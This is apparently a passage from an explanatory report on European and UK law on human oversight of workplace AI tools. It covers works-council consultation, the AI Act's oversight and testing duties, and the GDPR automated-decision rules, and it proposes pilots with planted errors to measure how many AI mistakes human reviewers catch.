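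The measurements may need a separate consultation. French employers must consult the council before deciding to use any technique that allows them to monitor employees' activity. Logging how long each claims handler looks at a recommendation, or how many planted errors she misses, would probably count. An employer could reasonably offer to report results only for groups and to keep them out of appraisals.

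### A magazine publisher told to run full tests

The clearest French example of a court treating a staff trial as a safeguard is the case of Gisi, an Infopro Digital publisher whose titles include *L'Usine nouvelle*. In July 2025 the court in Créteil suspended the use of generative AI at Gisi and a sister company, according to *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, by the journalists' union SNJ. The staff working groups on AI could continue, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, so the court distinguished discussing the technology from using it.

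By September 2026 the same court had also suspended Gisi's plan to cut the jobs of eight copy editors, who check and improve articles and lay out the pages. AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* reports that the company thought AI could do 70 per cent of their tasks and wanted to give the rest to two new production editors. The court found that, without a trial in real conditions, the plan posed a serious risk to the physical and mental health of several groups of staff. It suspended the cuts until the company had run complete tests. Gisi reserved the right to appeal and said it would continue testing by producing whole issues.

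Whole issues are a better test than single articles, as the company's own estimate shows. If the tasks take equal time, 30 per cent of eight jobs is 2.4 jobs, more than the two new editors can do. Someone also has to check the AI's corrections, which the copy editors didn't have to do before. A test on one article could show that the AI finds spelling mistakes but miss that two people have forty articles to read on the evening before printing.

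The court was concerned with the health of the staff, so a test could satisfy it and still provide little information about the quality of the magazine. To measure both, Gisi could produce some issues the old way and some the new way, plant the same number of factual errors in each, and record the errors that reach the final proofs and the hours people worked. The copy editors should help choose the errors, since they know which ones usually slip through. Both they and management have an interest in the result, so neither side should mark the proofs alone.

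### Germany's works councils

German works councils have a stronger right over some technology. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs their agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this to include any device capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A claims tool that logs who approved which refusal can be used to monitor the handlers, so a German insurer would normally have to settle the terms of a pilot with its works council first.

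The employer must also inform the council in good time when it plans to use AI in work processes. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can call in an expert without first proving that it needs one, though it must still agree with the employer on the person and the cost. This matters for a pilot because the council needs someone who can ask what the tool's errors look like and whether the planted errors resemble them.

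These rights also have limits. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer had no access to what the accounts recorded, so it could not monitor anyone. The German rule protects staff well against monitoring, but less well against changes in who actually makes decisions. On similar facts, a French council could probably rely on the Paris Court of Appeal's wide reading of "new technology".

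The legal minimum doesn't cover how an employer should organise the introduction of an AI system. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, has proposed a procedure for this, which Stowasser and Suchy divide into four phases in *Introduction of AI systems in companies*.

| Phase | What the company and its staff do | On the claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and effects | Agree what the system is for and assess its consequences | Decide whether the tool should speed up payments or reduce wrong refusals |
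| Planning and design | Design how people and the AI work together, and settle the use of data | Decide whether the handler sees the photographs before the recommendation |
| Preparation and introduction | Train staff, reorganise tasks and run pilots | Let some handlers use the tool and report what gets in their way |
| Evaluation and adjustment | Keep reviewing the system and use what staff have learnt | Check six months later whether handlers still open the photographs |

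In the trial phase, staff use the system before the company introduces it everywhere. They and their representatives then help work out what has to change in the AI, the training or the organisation of work. If a handler reports that she has no time to open the invoice, the company might give her a different screen, a course or a lower daily quota, and the pilot should help it choose.

The procedure places pilots in the third phase, after the company has designed the system, which is late to discover that handlers regrade every claim instead of checking the tool. Paper mock-ups and planted errors on closed claims would fit better in the second phase, when changes are still easy to make. Like the French advice from LaborIA, the procedure involves staff early but does not specify how many errors would be too many.

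Stowasser and Suchy suggest that companies could form a permanent AI council with equal representation for both sides, or sign "living agreements" that they adjust regularly as a system learns. This would address a weakness of one-off consultation. A council may agree to a tool that handlers overrule easily, but a later update could make it so reliable that they stop checking its output. Stowasser and Suchy also warn that lawmakers designed co-determination to cover systems that monitor what employees do, not systems that predict what they will do.

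### What the overseer must be able to do

The works-council rules apply to the claims tool, but the EU AI Act's main rules on human oversight probably don't. They cover "high-risk" systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. However, a tool the insurer uses to rank applicants for claims-handler jobs is high-risk.

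Article 14 is about how the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to build it. A person must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer has to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
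- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

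The division makes sense because the provider and the employer control different things. The provider of the recruitment tool can build a button that moves a rejected applicant back onto the shortlist, but it can't stop the employer from giving a recruiter 300 applications to review in one morning. The employer can't add an explanation that the provider never built, though it can give the recruiter more time.

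The AI Act gives providers the duty to address awareness of automation bias, although much of the cause lies with the employer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise this focus on providers. A warning on the screen might satisfy a narrow reading of the duty, but a recruiter who knows all about automation bias can still follow the ranking when she is tired. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for oversight. The Act deals fairly directly with two of them, power and knowledge, but much less with whether the overseer can stay attentive or has any reason to object. The Joint Research Centre's experiment showed that people who are free to disregard a biased system's output don't necessarily do so.

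Under the AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must also inform people, such as job applicants, about whom the system makes or helps make decisions. The Act doesn't require the employer to consult workers, but it lets member states keep rules that are more favourable to them. A French employer therefore can't substitute an AI Act notice for its works council's opinion.

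### Testing on real people, and the new dates

The Act has separate rules for testing some high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Under Article 60, the provider needs a testing plan and the approval of the authority that supervises the market. No reply within 30 days generally counts as approval, unless national law rules this out. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it explains why.

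Participants normally have to give informed consent, and they can withdraw without disadvantage. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This last condition can be hard to meet for a recruitment tool, because the provider can reverse a rejection only until someone else has accepted the job.

These rules are for providers testing an unfinished system. An employer that buys a finished recruitment tool and tries it on real applicants is a deployer, and the ordinary duties apply from the first day of use. Calling the exercise a pilot does not change this, just as the label made little difference in Nanterre. An employer can avoid most of these difficulties by starting with invented applications, or with closed ones if data-protection law allows it.

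As of early October 2026, the Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The works-council rules and data-protection law place more immediate limits on employers. A pilot in 2027 could still change which system an employer buys before the duties apply.

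### When the score is already the decision

Data-protection law addresses whether a human made the decision at all, which the AI Act mostly leaves aside. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the decision. For a long time, a company could hope to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the result.

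In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder with its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied the score, while the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, there would have been a gap in the protection, because the bank would have had an employee involved but would not have known how the score was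 calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, said it had made no decision to explain.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits the judgment well. The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court looked at what actually determined the outcome. The same reasoning probably applies within a single organisation. If so, a public office could not rely on its clerks' right to overrule a profile if they hardly ever use it.

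The judgment doesn't define "strongly", though, and a high rate of agreement isn't enough to establish it. As with the Polish profiles, one would also have to know what the bank's staff would have decided without the score.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK has rewritten its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The new rules, which have applied since February 2026, allow significant automated decisions more widely than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person affected about it and let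 them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

The statute doesn't define meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, revised in 2023 before the law changed. Under that guidance, reviewers should actively check the recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider all the available information as well as factors the system leaves out. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show they have really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

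This goes further than a right to click "overrule", because the organisation needs evidence that reviewers used their judgement. But a reviewer can produce that evidence without using any judgement, by writing "file checked, agree with score" under every case. The guidance sensibly treats routine agreement as a reason to look more closely. Treating it as proof that reviewers aren't using their judgement would be unfair to staff who work with a very accurate system, and might lead them to reject a few sound recommendations just to have some disagreements on record.

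### What a pilot could prove

None of these laws prescribes a particular test with staff, but an employer can design one around them. The table uses the recruitment tool.

| What the law requires | What the pilot could record |
|---|---|
| The overseer understands the tool's limits | Whether she can predict which kinds of application it gets wrong |
| She stays aware of automation bias | How many wrong recommendations she accepts, compared with the mistakes of recruiters without the tool |
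| She can reverse the output | Whether an applicant she reinstates actually gets an invitation |
| She can stop the tool | How long it takes, in a drill, before it really stops |
| She has authority and support | Her minutes per application, and whether overrides count against her |
| A human is meaningfully involved | How often her first view prevails when the tool disagrees |

The fourth test takes an afternoon. The last test requires recruiters to record their own view before they see the tool's. If they nearly always give way when the tool disagrees, the employer would struggle to call their involvement meaningful. The employer should also check who was right, because a recruiter who gives way to a better judgement may still be thinking about the decision.

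The employer also needs enough cases. Suppose it decides beforehand that its recruiters must catch at least half of the tool's serious errors, and 20 recruiters each see five planted ones. They catch 60 of the 100. If all the answers were independent, the employer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was above about 52 per cent, and the recruiters would pass. If each recruiter's answers were moderately similar to one another, to the same degree as in the claims test, the lower limit would fall to about 49 per cent, which is encouraging but just short of the standard.

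A pass wouldn't guarantee that a regulator or judge would agree. Planted errors are more common than real ones, and an authority might reasonably think that half is too few when people's jobs are at stake. The evidence would still be better than a job description and a training certificate, which show only that the employer gave someone the task.

A pilot can also produce evidence against the employer. If the employer learns from a pilot that recruiters catch 30 per cent of serious errors and launches the tool anyway, an applicant's lawyer may later ask for the report. Some companies will conclude that they are safer not knowing how many errors their recruiters miss. A rule that rewards paperwork on oversight but doesn't require anyone to measure how well oversight works makes it more tempting to avoid finding out.

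### Oversight without a pass mark

The AI Act has stricter testing requirements for high-risk AI systems than for the people who oversee them. Providers must test a system against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act does not require a similar threshold for human oversight. A provider could report that its recruitment tool is right 92 per cent of the time and that a trained recruiter reviews every result, without saying how many of the tool's errors the recruiter catches.

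In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted public agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. The hospital and hiring experiments give his first point considerable support, although the call screeners in Allegheny County did correct many wrong scores.

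Defenders of the Act can answer that no single pass mark would make sense, because a radiologist who misses one cancer in ten does far more harm than a recruiter who overlooks one good applicant in ten. A legal minimum could also backfire. If overseers had to catch 80 per cent of errors, they could do so by objecting to nearly everything, and a limit on false alarms would have to vary with how often the system is wrong. European technical standards may eventually add detail, and the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives courts some room to ask for results.

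These are good reasons not to write a number into the law, but the law could still require a measurement. Lawmakers could let each provider and employer set the threshold, as the Act already lets providers set the thresholds for testing the system. The employer would have to set a minimum catch rate and a limit on false alarms before the test, justify both to the works council and the authority, and repeat the test after major updates. The employer could still choose thresholds that are too lenient, but the staff, the authority and a rejected applicant would have figures to dispute, rather than only an assurance that a human reviews every decision.
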